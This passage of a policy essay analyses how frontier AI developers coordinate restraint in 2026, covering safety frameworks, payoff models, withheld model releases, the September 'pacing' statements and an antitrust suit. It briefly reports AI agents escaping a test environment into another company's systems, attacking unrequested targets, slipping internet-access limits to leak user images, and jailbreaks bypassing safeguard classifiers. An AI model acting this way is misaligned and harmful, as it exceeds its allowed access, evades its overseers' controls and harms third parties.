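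Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal duties. Gallagher says that this document sets risk levels without binding safeguards for each, while the more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary. A rival would therefore learn less from Anthropic's legal obligations than from promises that Anthropic is free to change. The policy analyst Dean Ball has argued that the law is right to leave the details open, since the technology is changing too fast for legislators to write good technical standards. That is a reasonable defence of the law as regulation, but competitors will find it harder to check compliance with flexible rules.

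In October 2026, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* called for collective action by developers, combined with government measures that would "facilitate monitoring and coordination" and change companies' incentives.

### Two views of what developers gain from restraint

Whether better monitoring would be enough depends on what a developer gains by racing ahead while others hold back. On one view, it always gains, because the lead brings customers and investment while the risks fall mostly on other people. Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted in 2024 that developers would discard their safety policies once those policies became inconvenient, because investors and suppliers of computing power would not tolerate lower returns.

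On the other view, a developer would rather hold back as long as it is confident that its rivals are doing the same. Its own staff and owners would also suffer in a catastrophe, and a lead is worth less if the technology is out of control. The difference is easier to see with numbers, which here show one developer's payoff:

| Developer | Rival | If a lone racer gains | If a lone racer loses |
|---|---|---|---|
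| Holds back | Holds back | 10 | 10 |
| Races | Holds back | 18 | 8 |
| Holds back | Races | 0 | 0 |
| Races | Races | 5 | 5 |

In the third column, racing is better whatever the rival does, so only the fear of a later response can restrain the developer. The payoffs match those in the earlier example of detection lags. If rivals learn of a breach only after six months, the monthly discount factor must be at least 0.92 for restraint to hold. Even at a zero interest rate, a developer would defect if it saw more than about an 8 percent chance each month that the race would end and make future cooperation worthless. Developers who expect AI to transform their own research soon may well think the chance is that high.

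In the last column, the developer wants to do whatever its rival does. If p is the probability that the rival holds back, holding back is better when

10p ≥ 8p + 5(1 − p), or p ≥ 5/7.

It therefore needs to be about 71 percent sure that its rival won't race. If there are four rivals and one racing is enough to spoil the outcome, it needs to be about 92 percent sure of each, assuming that they decide independently. A credible announcement could provide enough confidence with one rival but might not with four. Sellers in the laboratory experiments had similar trouble when there were more than two of them.

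Past behaviour does not show which view is right. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with threats to humanity, asked all developers to pause their largest training runs for six months, and none did. Felstead points out that no developer could be confident that the others would pause too, and under either view that doubt would be enough to prevent a pause. Anthropic's statement that it expects to pause if others verifiably do fits the more hopeful view. But a company that planned to race ahead would also have reason to say this if it thought its rivals might pause first.

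OpenAI's pause in August is better evidence because pausing was a sacrifice, and the company did it without waiting for anyone else. However, its models had recently broken out of a test environment and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, so OpenAI had urgent reasons of its own to improve security. The pause shows that a developer will sometimes slow down alone for a short time, but not that it would give up a lead for months.

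### Regulators and customers as the audience

Apart from any influence on rivals, developers have good reasons to publish frameworks. Williams and colleagues note that a reputation for safety can attract customers, business partners and skilled staff. It can also protect a company after an accident and give it more say over future regulation. The voluntary frameworks did become a basis for the laws in California, New York and Europe. Anthropic says that public goals also push its own teams to do safety work that commercial priorities might otherwise crowd out.

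These reasons explain the thresholds and safeguards well. They also explain part of the competitor clauses, because a developer that says it cannot hold back alone gives governments an argument for regulating all developers. Anthropic made that link directly in its 2024 clause, promising to lobby for regulation if it lowered its safeguards.

But Anthropic's promise to match its competitors' safeguards once all of them have strong ones is most useful to those competitors, who can act on it. Governments and customers do not need to know about it. Anthropic says in its policy that it hopes such commitments will help prevent a "race to the bottom" if other developers also invest in "legible demonstrations" that they are putting safety first.

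## Withheld and staged releases: whether rivals follow

Rivals can try a model the day a developer releases it, but they cannot easily tell a model that was quietly withheld from one that was never finished. They learn that a developer is holding a model back only if the developer announces that the model exists and that most people cannot have it. Developers have done this through staged release, which means giving a model to selected users first and to the public later or never.

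### GPT-2 in 2019

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue text in fluent prose. It published the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and withheld the largest, with 1.5 billion. OpenAI feared that people would use the largest version to write misleading news, impersonate others online and automate spam. It also wanted to give other researchers time to discuss how to publish such work. It released the two middle versions in May and August and the largest on 5 November.

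Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models, and a team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington also adopted staged releases. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, planned to publish his own version of GPT-2 but changed his mind after talking to people at OpenAI and elsewhere. But in August, two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published a copy of the largest model, which they had built using about $50,000 worth of computing. They reasoned that if they could build it, so could people with worse intentions.

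OpenAI withheld its own full model for about two more months. By November it had found no strong evidence of misuse, and survey respondents rated the full model's text only slightly more credible than the next largest version's.

Some restraint spread in 2019, but not through announcements alone. OpenAI had also spoken privately with several groups that had copied GPT-2. Most of these groups also had no product to sell, so by holding back they gave up some recognition but little money.

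### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic had much more to lose in April 2026, when it withheld Claude Mythos Preview because the model could find and exploit software flaws. About 50 organisations received access through Project Glasswing, a programme for securing important software, and by June they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic hoped to offer similar abilities to everyone once it had safeguards that reliably prevented misuse. It expected another company to release a model with similar hacking skills in six to 18 months, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026).

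Sceptics thought Anthropic was exaggerating Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, reviewed the public evidence and separated two skills that the debate had often confused. For one of them, exploiting known flaws, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and placed Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released soon afterwards, was about three months ahead of the same trend.

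The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. In May, serious flaws recorded at 21 organisations were 262 percent above the 2025 baseline. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in usage credits, so the organisations may simply have searched harder. The maintainers of curl, which is heavily audited, got one minor flaw and four false alarms from Mythos Preview. Epoch AI concluded that the model was better at finding flaws mainly because it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws mattered.

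This supports Anthropic's decision to restrict the model, since an attacker needs a working exploit as well as a flaw, but it does not support the estimate of at least six months. In June, 80 days after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that its new model was competitive with Mythos Preview on one exploit benchmark while using about a third as much output.

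### What the developers did in 2026

| Date | Decision | How long the restriction lasted |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic limits Mythos Preview to selected organisations | Nine weeks until a public model of the same class |
| 14 April | OpenAI limits GPT-5.4-Cyber to vetted defenders | No end date announced |
| 23 April | OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 to the public with guardrails | None |
| 7 May | OpenAI limits GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted defenders | No end date announced |
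| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and limits Mythos 5 to partners | None for Fable 5 |
| 12 June | Anthropic suspends both models after a US government order | 19 days for Fable 5 |
| 26 June | OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 at the government's request | 13 days, to the scheduled public release |
| 21 July | Google limits Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber to governments and trusted partners | No end date announced |
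| 30 September | Google limits Gemini 4 Argon to cybersecurity experts | No public release date at launch |

A company has matched a rival's restraint only if it had a comparable model and would otherwise have released it more widely. Several of these decisions look like matching but may not meet both conditions.

### OpenAI restricts a product but not its main model

OpenAI's restricted models in April and May do not meet the second condition. OpenAI said in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that its safeguards were good enough for broad release of its current models, and probably of more powerful ones to come. It restricted only the versions it had deliberately made less likely to refuse hacking tasks. It offered them through a programme that had started in February, two months before Anthropic's announcement.

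On 9 April, Axios reported that OpenAI would stagger the release of its new model. It then corrected the story, now titled *Scoop* (2026), to say that the plan concerned a separate security product. A competitor that relied on the first version would have believed that OpenAI was following Anthropic.

On 21 April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called Anthropic's approach "fear-based marketing", and two days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public, according to the news site Claw Times. *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays*, an essay from the education company DeepLearning.AI, quotes him comparing Anthropic to someone who announces a bomb and then sells a bomb shelter for $100 million.

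The public version of GPT-5.5 had strict guardrails, and Epoch AI found the model much weaker than Mythos Preview at developing exploits, so calling its release a breach of the restraint Anthropic had shown would be too strong. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) at first reported similar results for the two models on a simulated corporate cyberattack. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed that attack in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three.

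Altman's accusation about marketing is hard to test, because restricting a dangerous model for safety reasons also advertises the model's power. But the accusation helps explain what competitors copied. The Verge Today's *Google wants to compete with anthropics mythos* describes companies "following suit" by offering their own tools for finding security flaws, and Google opened one to invited experts in May. These companies were competing in the ordinary way, by entering a market that Anthropic had shown to be valuable.

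### Computing power and the end of Anthropic's restriction

Anthropic may also have lacked the computing power to serve everyone. In late April it proposed giving about 70 more companies access to Mythos, and the White House objected. The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026) reports that officials worried about security and about whether Anthropic had enough capacity to serve the new users without disrupting the government's own use. Anthropic replied that "compute is not a constraint", as quoted in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). From then on, the government was at least partly responsible for how many organisations had access.

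On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which it described as a model of the same class made safe for general use. Separate AI systems called classifiers check each request, and a weaker model answers those that concern hacking, biology or chemistry, or that look like attempts to copy the model. This happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats the safeguards across a class of harmful requests. They found none, although AISI made some progress towards one. Anthropic released Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, only to selected partners.

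This sequence fits the safety explanation fairly well, because Anthropic said in April what would end the restriction and then built the safeguards. Capacity still affected the terms, since Anthropic planned to include Fable 5 in its subscriptions for two weeks, then remove it until it had enough computing power. But if capacity had been the main reason for withholding Mythos Preview, Anthropic would have had little need to make the public version refuse so many harmless requests.

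Competition probably influenced the timing too. GPT-5.5 had been public for almost seven weeks, and Anthropic said it wanted to release Fable 5 as soon as it safely could, "even at the cost of overly broad safeguards". In *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower*, the technology newsletter Stratechery asks why a company that believed its model was so dangerous would release it at all, and looks to Anthropic's economic position for an explanation. A safety-minded company under commercial pressure might have behaved this way.

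### Government orders in June

Three days after the release, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that barred foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws despite its safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could find the same flaws. The company still trained a new classifier, which blocked the technique more than 99 percent of the time. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

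While those controls were in force, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6. This was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI first gave access to about 20 companies whose participation the government had approved. It said the model's large advance in ability was another reason for a phased release, but objected to such government checks as a "long-term default". Holmberg's *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (2026) reported that the White House then cleared a public release for 9 July.

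On 26 June, both companies were withholding their best models from the public. The government was an obvious outside cause, though someone who saw only the withholding might have suspected coordination.

The government's influence may outlast these two episodes. An executive order of 2 June asks developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to powerful models before a wider release. Cravath's *Artificial Intelligence Industry Developments* (2026) notes that the order expressly creates no licensing requirement. But critics quoted in Roytburg and Nolan's *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (2026) think an informal licensing system has emerged, without published criteria. Developers that expect officials to object may all stage their releases without any of them responding to a competitor.

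The dispute over Fable 5's safeguards also led Anthropic to begin drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale would rate each technique on how much ability it adds, how many tasks it works for, how easily an attacker can use it and how easy it is to discover. It could help developers settle terms for safeguards, but they are cooperating on it directly rather than inferring it from one another's releases.

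### Google and the other developers

Google's decision in September most closely matches Anthropic's in April, because Google withheld its most powerful model rather than a specialised version. Its chief AI architect, Koray Kavukçuoğlu, wrote that releasing such abilities safely "requires a phased approach", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*. Google gave a similar reason in July, when it restricted Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber to give defenders a head start (Google DeepMind, 2026).

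Google was probably not matching Anthropic's restraint, because it held back after its competitors had already stopped withholding their main models. By September the public had been able to use Fable 5 for three months. Google was also voluntarily giving the government early access, which fits the executive order of 2 June. The next step appears partly commercial, since Kanchwala's *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders* reported that wider access would begin with paying developers and subscribers to Google's AI Ultra plan. Google may have learned from Anthropic how to stage a release, but it did not need Anthropic to keep holding back in order to stage its own.

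Meta probably had nothing comparable to withhold in the spring. Its Muse Spark scored zero on CyScenarioBench, which requires a model to carry out a cyberattack from start to finish, compared with 29 percent for Mythos Preview. Epoch AI lists no score on that test for xAI, so its data can't show whether xAI had such a model. A developer whose model lacks a dangerous ability neither matches nor undercuts a rival's decision to withhold by releasing it.

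### What open-weight releases do to restraint

Chinese developers raise a different problem, because many of them publish their models' weights (parameters). Anyone can then run the model on their own computers and remove its safeguards. The developer cannot check who is using the model, and once people have downloaded the weights, it cannot suspend access for every user, the way Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June.

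Suppose a certain model would let attackers exploit 1,000 software flaws, and defenders with early access to it fix 15 percent of the remaining flaws each month. If every developer withholds such models for a year, about 140 flaws remain when attackers get access. If one developer publishes the weights of an equally capable model after four months, about 520 remain. The other developers then gain little by continuing to withhold their models, and they still lose sales.

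One developer can undo every other developer's restraint by publishing its model's weights, because copying them costs almost nothing. An airline, by contrast, needs more aircraft to replace the seats its rivals remove. Retaliation is also less useful than it was for airlines, because it cannot recall weights that have already been published.

How soon a withheld capability becomes available elsewhere depends on how far open models lag behind. The legal and policy journal Just Security argues that withholding Mythos Preview "only buys time", because Chinese companies have repeatedly caught up with American models within months. The security company AISLE says even small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic presented as Mythos Preview's discoveries. That is weaker evidence than it seems, since recognising a flaw is easier than finding it in a large program or building an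 exploit for it.

Open models also change what counts as a dangerous release. When Anthropic defended Fable 5 in June, it said that other models could find the same flaws, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which publishes the weights of its Kimi K2 models. Similarly, the proposed jailbreak scale gives a technique a lower score if widely available tools, including weaker models, can already do the same thing. As open models improve, a developer could release more dangerous abilities while keeping to the same written standard. The competitor clauses in safety frameworks can also have this effect.

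Withholding a model may slow open developers, however, because some of them train their models on the answers of American models, a practice called distillation. Anthropic has accused Alibaba of using 25,000 fraudulent accounts to collect about 29 million exchanges with Claude. A developer that limits access to its best model makes such copying harder, which protects its commercial lead as well as the public, so it has a reason to hold back even if no rival follows.

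## The September 2026 statements on slowing AI development

Until September 2026, AI developers mostly announced restraint for one model or one company at a time. Within nine hours on Saturday 12 September, leaders of four rival developers publicly backed "pacing", a deliberate, industry-wide slowdown in the development of more capable AI models.

### The weeks before

In July, 1,171 of the developers' employees had already signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The signatories included Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic and John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines. *Pacing the Frontier* says that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that each is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools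 for slowing down, but does not ask anyone to slow down yet.

Schulman said he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that developers might need to coordinate. Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it and also knows that everyone else does. Sellers in the Chapman laboratory markets seem to have lacked common knowledge, since a third seller made each one unsure what the others believed. A public statement can create common knowledge more easily than private talks between pairs of companies.

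On 6 September Pachocki called for an industry slowdown. According to *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (Constantin 2026), OpenAI reported the same day that AI agents did 3.1 workdays of work for every human workday. A few days later the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading companies of gambling with people's lives. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui 2026) reports that by 11 September Altman had told OpenAI's staff that the company might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals. At least one of the companies that answered Anthropic on 12 September was already considering a slowdown, and all of them were under the same public pressure, so the speed of their replies is weaker evidence of coordination than it seems.

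### Nine hours on 12 September

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, began the exchange with a 3,800-word essay. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, gives the times, in US Eastern time:

| Time | Speaker | What he endorsed | What he left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 a.m. | Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Slower improvement in AI capabilities, and outside evaluators inside Anthropic at once | How much slower, and for how long |
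| 11 a.m. | Elon Musk, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | The essay in general: "Dario is right" | Whether SpaceXAI would do any of it |
| 12:30 p.m. | Sam Altman, OpenAI | The view "that we need to pace the frontier" | Which of Amodei's proposals OpenAI would adopt |
| 7 p.m. | Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | The essay's direction, which he called "correct" | The details, which "need working through" |

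Musk followed up by repeating his view that artificial general intelligence is a greater danger to humanity than nuclear weapons (Gibson, 2026, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*). His view explains why he might want a slowdown but not what his company would do. Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, did not commit Google to anything.

Over the next few days, Altman added that Amodei's plan for outside evaluators was a "great idea" and that OpenAI would do the same. He also wrote that AI progress would still be rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be", and that slowing down would be worth it. Huamani and Chan (2026) report these remarks in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*.

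In an interview recorded the day before the essay appeared, Altman also said that OpenAI would not go public that year because it had too much safety work to do. This was the costliest decision that any of the four announced that day, though it was not a reply to Amodei.

### What Amodei proposed

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been improving much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. He was also alarmed by the break-in at Hugging Face, in which a group of OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers.

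He thought earlier calls for a pause had made little sense, because the models of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later models. Current models can deceive and carry out cyberattacks, so he expected safety researchers to make good use of extra time now.

Under Amodei's plan, developers would keep training models but take "adequate time to align and safeguard" them, and outsiders would confirm that they had. Each developer would give a team of evaluators, such as METR, roughly the access an employee has, including an office, a badge and a laptop. The evaluators would check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine its training methods as well as its finished models. Amodei compared them to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks.

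Anthropic committed to this part of the plan immediately and asked governments to require it of other developers. Vonk (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic wants to slow AI down* that this was the only commitment in the essay and that the rest was a request to everyone else.

The political scientist David Karpf (2026) objects to the comparison with banks in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* He argues that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. METR has no such power, but evaluators could still help developers coordinate, because a rival that learns of a broken promise can respond by speeding up its own work.

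Amodei also wanted developers in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". He wrote that government mediation would help and that some safety conversations between developers would need a narrow antitrust waiver, a request others dispute.

Finally, he wanted democratic governments to negotiate with authoritarian ones. He thought a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be easiest to achieve, followed by joint testing of models before release, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and, hardest of all, a general slowdown or pause.

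### How much time China's position allows

Amodei wrote that pacing among democracies would be "limited by the lead that U.S. companies have over authoritarian regimes", chiefly China. If American developers slowed by more than that lead, Chinese projects would overtake them.

Suppose Chinese developers are eight months behind and keep working at full speed. If American developers work at three quarters of their normal speed, they lose a quarter of a month of their lead every month, and it lasts 32 months. By then they are eight months behind their own original schedule. At half speed the lead lasts only 16 months, but they are again eight months behind schedule when it runs out. For a lead of L months and a speed s, as a fraction of normal speed:

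Time until the lead is gone = L / (1 − s)

Total delay = (1 − s) × L / (1 − s) = L

American developers can therefore choose how quickly to use up the lead, but they cannot gain more time than the lead itself.

Amodei hoped for "an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability. If Chinese companies are only months behind, American developers could not gain that much time by slowing down among themselves. This assumes that Chinese progress does not depend on American progress, but Chinese developers that train on the answers of American models would slow down somewhat too, which would allow a longer delay. Amodei also wants to preserve the American lead through export controls.

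The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks even two years would not be enough. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, which would probably require an agreement with China. The group favors pausing AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious.

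### Talks that had already begun

Two days after the essay, Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption. The next day Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) describes these events and covers a case that four consumers filed on 18 September.

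The joint work must have started before Amodei published his essay, so the statements of 12 September are a poor test of what rivals can achieve through public announcements alone. Three of the four companies had a private channel, as the vitamin makers did when they announced prices in the trade press. Whether the companies' discussions restrained competition depends on what they covered. They could exchange advice on containing AI agents without restraining competition, but an agreement on when to train the next model would restrain it directly.

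Lehane did not name SpaceXAI, so Musk's reply is the most likely of the three to have been a response to the essay alone. It was also the vaguest.

### A promise with no number in it

The four leaders settled on slowing down but specified almost no terms. General Electric had given Westinghouse a multiplier of 0.76, and airline executives had compared their growth with GDP, but nobody on 12 September gave a rate, a date or a limit on computing power. Altman's phrase, "slower than it otherwise could be", compares a company's progress with a pace nobody will ever observe. A developer could double its rate of progress and still claim to have kept the promise, as long as it could have gone faster.

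Signalling assent was much easier, since each leader did it in a sentence or two that all the others could read. In the earlier example, a developer wants to hold back only if all its rivals do. With three rivals, it must be about 89 percent sure that each will hold back. Hearing all three endorse a slowdown on the same day could raise its confidence, but probably not by much, because the endorsements were cheap talk.

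Rivals could observe compliance only through the evaluators, who would see whether a company followed its own safety practices. The evaluators could not judge whether it was developing AI slowly enough until someone defined "slowly". Huamani and Chan quote Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution as saying that such auditing would remain "company-controlled" until companies publish firm commitments.

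None of the four said how he would respond if a rival did not slow down, whereas Valassis's chief executive had told News America exactly what would happen if it kept pursuing his customers. Amodei looked to governments to hold other developers to the same rules. Government enforcement would be more reliable, but the developers would not be able to enforce the slowdown by themselves.

### What the companies did by early December

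| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September | OpenAI pauses training and evaluation of its most capable models |
| 29 September | Six companies sign a White House accord on AI safety |
| October | Altman presents three pacing proposals to OpenAI's staff |
| November | Anthropic and OpenAI release new models, and Anthropic lists its shares on the stock market |
| 30 November | Anthropic reveals that it has delayed training its next model, and OpenAI's leaders propose a limit on superintelligence |

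The companies came closest to matching one another on outside evaluators. By the end of November, Anthropic and OpenAI each had them working inside the company. But the White House may have influenced this too. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord of 29 September was voluntary and covered internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Amodei later wrote that it advocated steps similar to his own. The accord included no request to slow down, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

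Discussion of an actual slowdown continued. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* describes Altman taking employees through three proposals the industry had discussed. It also expresses doubt that all the frontier developers could agree on how to pace development together.

OpenAI's September pause followed a series of security incidents. In one, an agent working on a search task found a gap in OpenAI's limits on internet access and reached a public chatbot service, which led to a leak of users' images. Others involved unauthorised access to government websites. These details come from TechCrunch, as relayed by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展"踩刹车"* (2026). OpenAI said the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage, but, as with its August pause, it had urgent reasons of its own to stop. The report of the pause came about two months later, so rivals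 could not have matched it at the time unless they had heard of it privately.

Anthropic's delay is better evidence of voluntary restraint. The company postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. It mainly wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment work. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

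Lifland estimates that the delay would set back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, although he thinks his model somewhat underestimates the effect. The two assessments are compatible because Anthropic can lose customers by delaying a training run, but its researchers keep working in the meantime, and much of AI progress comes from their work.

He thinks another of Anthropic's measures could matter more. After training a model that "advances the frontier", the company will wait 14 days before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. It described this as an experiment. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. These are Lifland's median estimates of the delay if each rule stayed in force while AI took over AI research:

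| Waiting period | Delay before AI fully automates AI research | Delay before AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

The estimates are very uncertain. Those for the longer period assume that it starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model, which Lifland calls generous.

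A waiting period is easier to coordinate on than anything the leaders said in September, because it is a single number that any developer can copy. An evaluator with an employee's access could also check whether staff had used a new model before the period ended. A developer would still have to decide which models advance the frontier, and could avoid the wait by deciding that a model does not.

Within hours of Amodei's second essay, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published a proposal to limit how far AI may exceed human intelligence. The limit would rise as confidence in safety methods grew, and developers would have to show that they had suitable safeguards before each increase. They argued that common standards would keep careful companies from falling behind, but did not explain who would enforce the standards.

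Both companies had meanwhile continued to release more capable models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol the same month. These releases broke no promise, since Amodei had said that pacing did not mean halting, but they show how little the September statements ruled out.

### Whether progress slowed

On 22 November OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), which reports its models' pretraining loss (lower is better) on OpenAI's own code over time. METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

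This is strong evidence that AI progress sped up in 2026, but it cannot show whether the September statements had any effect. The faster rate was measured over a period that began about eight months before the statements and ended only ten weeks after them. If the loss had fallen at seven times the old rate from 1 January to 12 September and then stopped falling, the average rate up to 22 November would still have been about five and a half times the old one.

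Even monthly figures would not settle the question. Developers plan large training runs well in advance, so models that finished training in the autumn mostly reflect earlier decisions. OpenAI also paused some training in August because of its security problems, which could explain a dip in September. Miller compared airline markets that the government's case affected more with markets it affected less. No similar comparison is possible here, because the leading American developers all endorsed pacing on the same day and OpenAI's record covers only OpenAI.

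### Why the companies might have spoken

David Sacks, a technology investor and former Trump administration official, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic that same Saturday night to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, their statements would be "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an "election-season psyop". Regulatory capture means an industry steers regulation to its own advantage, and a psyop is an attempt to manipulate public opinion. The midterm elections were less than two months away, and Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing to force a pause and make the most advanced AI illegal. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown with terms set by others.

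Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, and argues that this is why nobody should rely on the industry to restrain itself. His criticism applies even if the companies are sincere. He adds that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares, and that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the sale. Others focus on the request for an antitrust exemption, which Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call "a ruse".

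Amodei describes Anthropic's strategy as a middle way between leaving AI to authoritarian states and building it recklessly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he explains how he thinks one company can make others safer, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which he says then become much more interested in the practice. He also says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead to act on its principles.

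The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that this can work but doubts that its benefits justify its drawbacks. Amodei admits that his strategy works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that Anthropic draws its rivals into a race to build superintelligence as well as a race to be safe, and he considers even Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate".

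The election theory fits the later evidence poorly. In July, employees had called for tools to pace AI, and Anthropic announced its training delay and waiting period almost four weeks after the vote. The theory that the companies want favourable regulation is harder to test, since Amodei's second essay is largely a proposal for legislation. However, he wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and he does not want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits. A company that mainly wanted protection would probably ask for the opposite. Strict rules can still favour companies large enough to afford compliance and help write the rules. Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller Canadian developer Cohere, warned that Amodei's plan would let "a handful of the most powerful labs" in one country set the standards for everyone.

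## Buist v. Anthropic: whether public statements can form an illegal agreement

On 18 September 2026, six days after the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind endorsed a slowdown, four customers sued the companies in federal court in California. The plaintiffs in *Buist v. Anthropic PBC* allege that the developers violated section 1 of the Sherman Act by agreeing to improve competing products more slowly. The airlines and the generator makers had denied restraining competition, but the AI companies' leaders had openly called for slower progress. The dispute is therefore mainly about whether the companies agreed to slow down and whether such an agreement is illegal.

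### Who sued and what they want

The plaintiffs live in Florida and California, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. They pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini, and want to represent everyone in the United States who does. They argue that subscriptions will be worth less if the models behind them improve more slowly, Huamani (2026) reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. Stan adds that they want a jury trial, an injunction and treble damages (three times the loss they can prove).

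They object to companies agreeing on collective restraint, which they call a "shortcut". They do not object if a company slows down by itself, or if companies ask the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between profit-making companies control its safety. He seems to share much of Amodei's fear but disagrees about who should act on it.

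The companies did not immediately respond when the Associated Press asked for comment the day after the filing, and no news of a ruling had appeared by early December. The plaintiffs will probably first face a motion to dismiss, which the judge will decide under *Twombly*.

### Offer, acceptance and confirmation

The plaintiffs have no leaked emails, confidential witnesses or minutes of meetings. Stan reports that they rely entirely on executives' public statements and press reports, and describe the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". Their evidence fits together roughly like this:

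| Date | Event | Use in the plaintiffs' case |
|---|---|---|
| July | Senior employees sign *Pacing the Frontier* | Coordination begins to take shape |
| 12 September | Amodei publishes his essay | Offer |
| 12 September | Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorse it | Acceptance |
| 14 September | Altman says OpenAI need not wait for an exemption | Intent |
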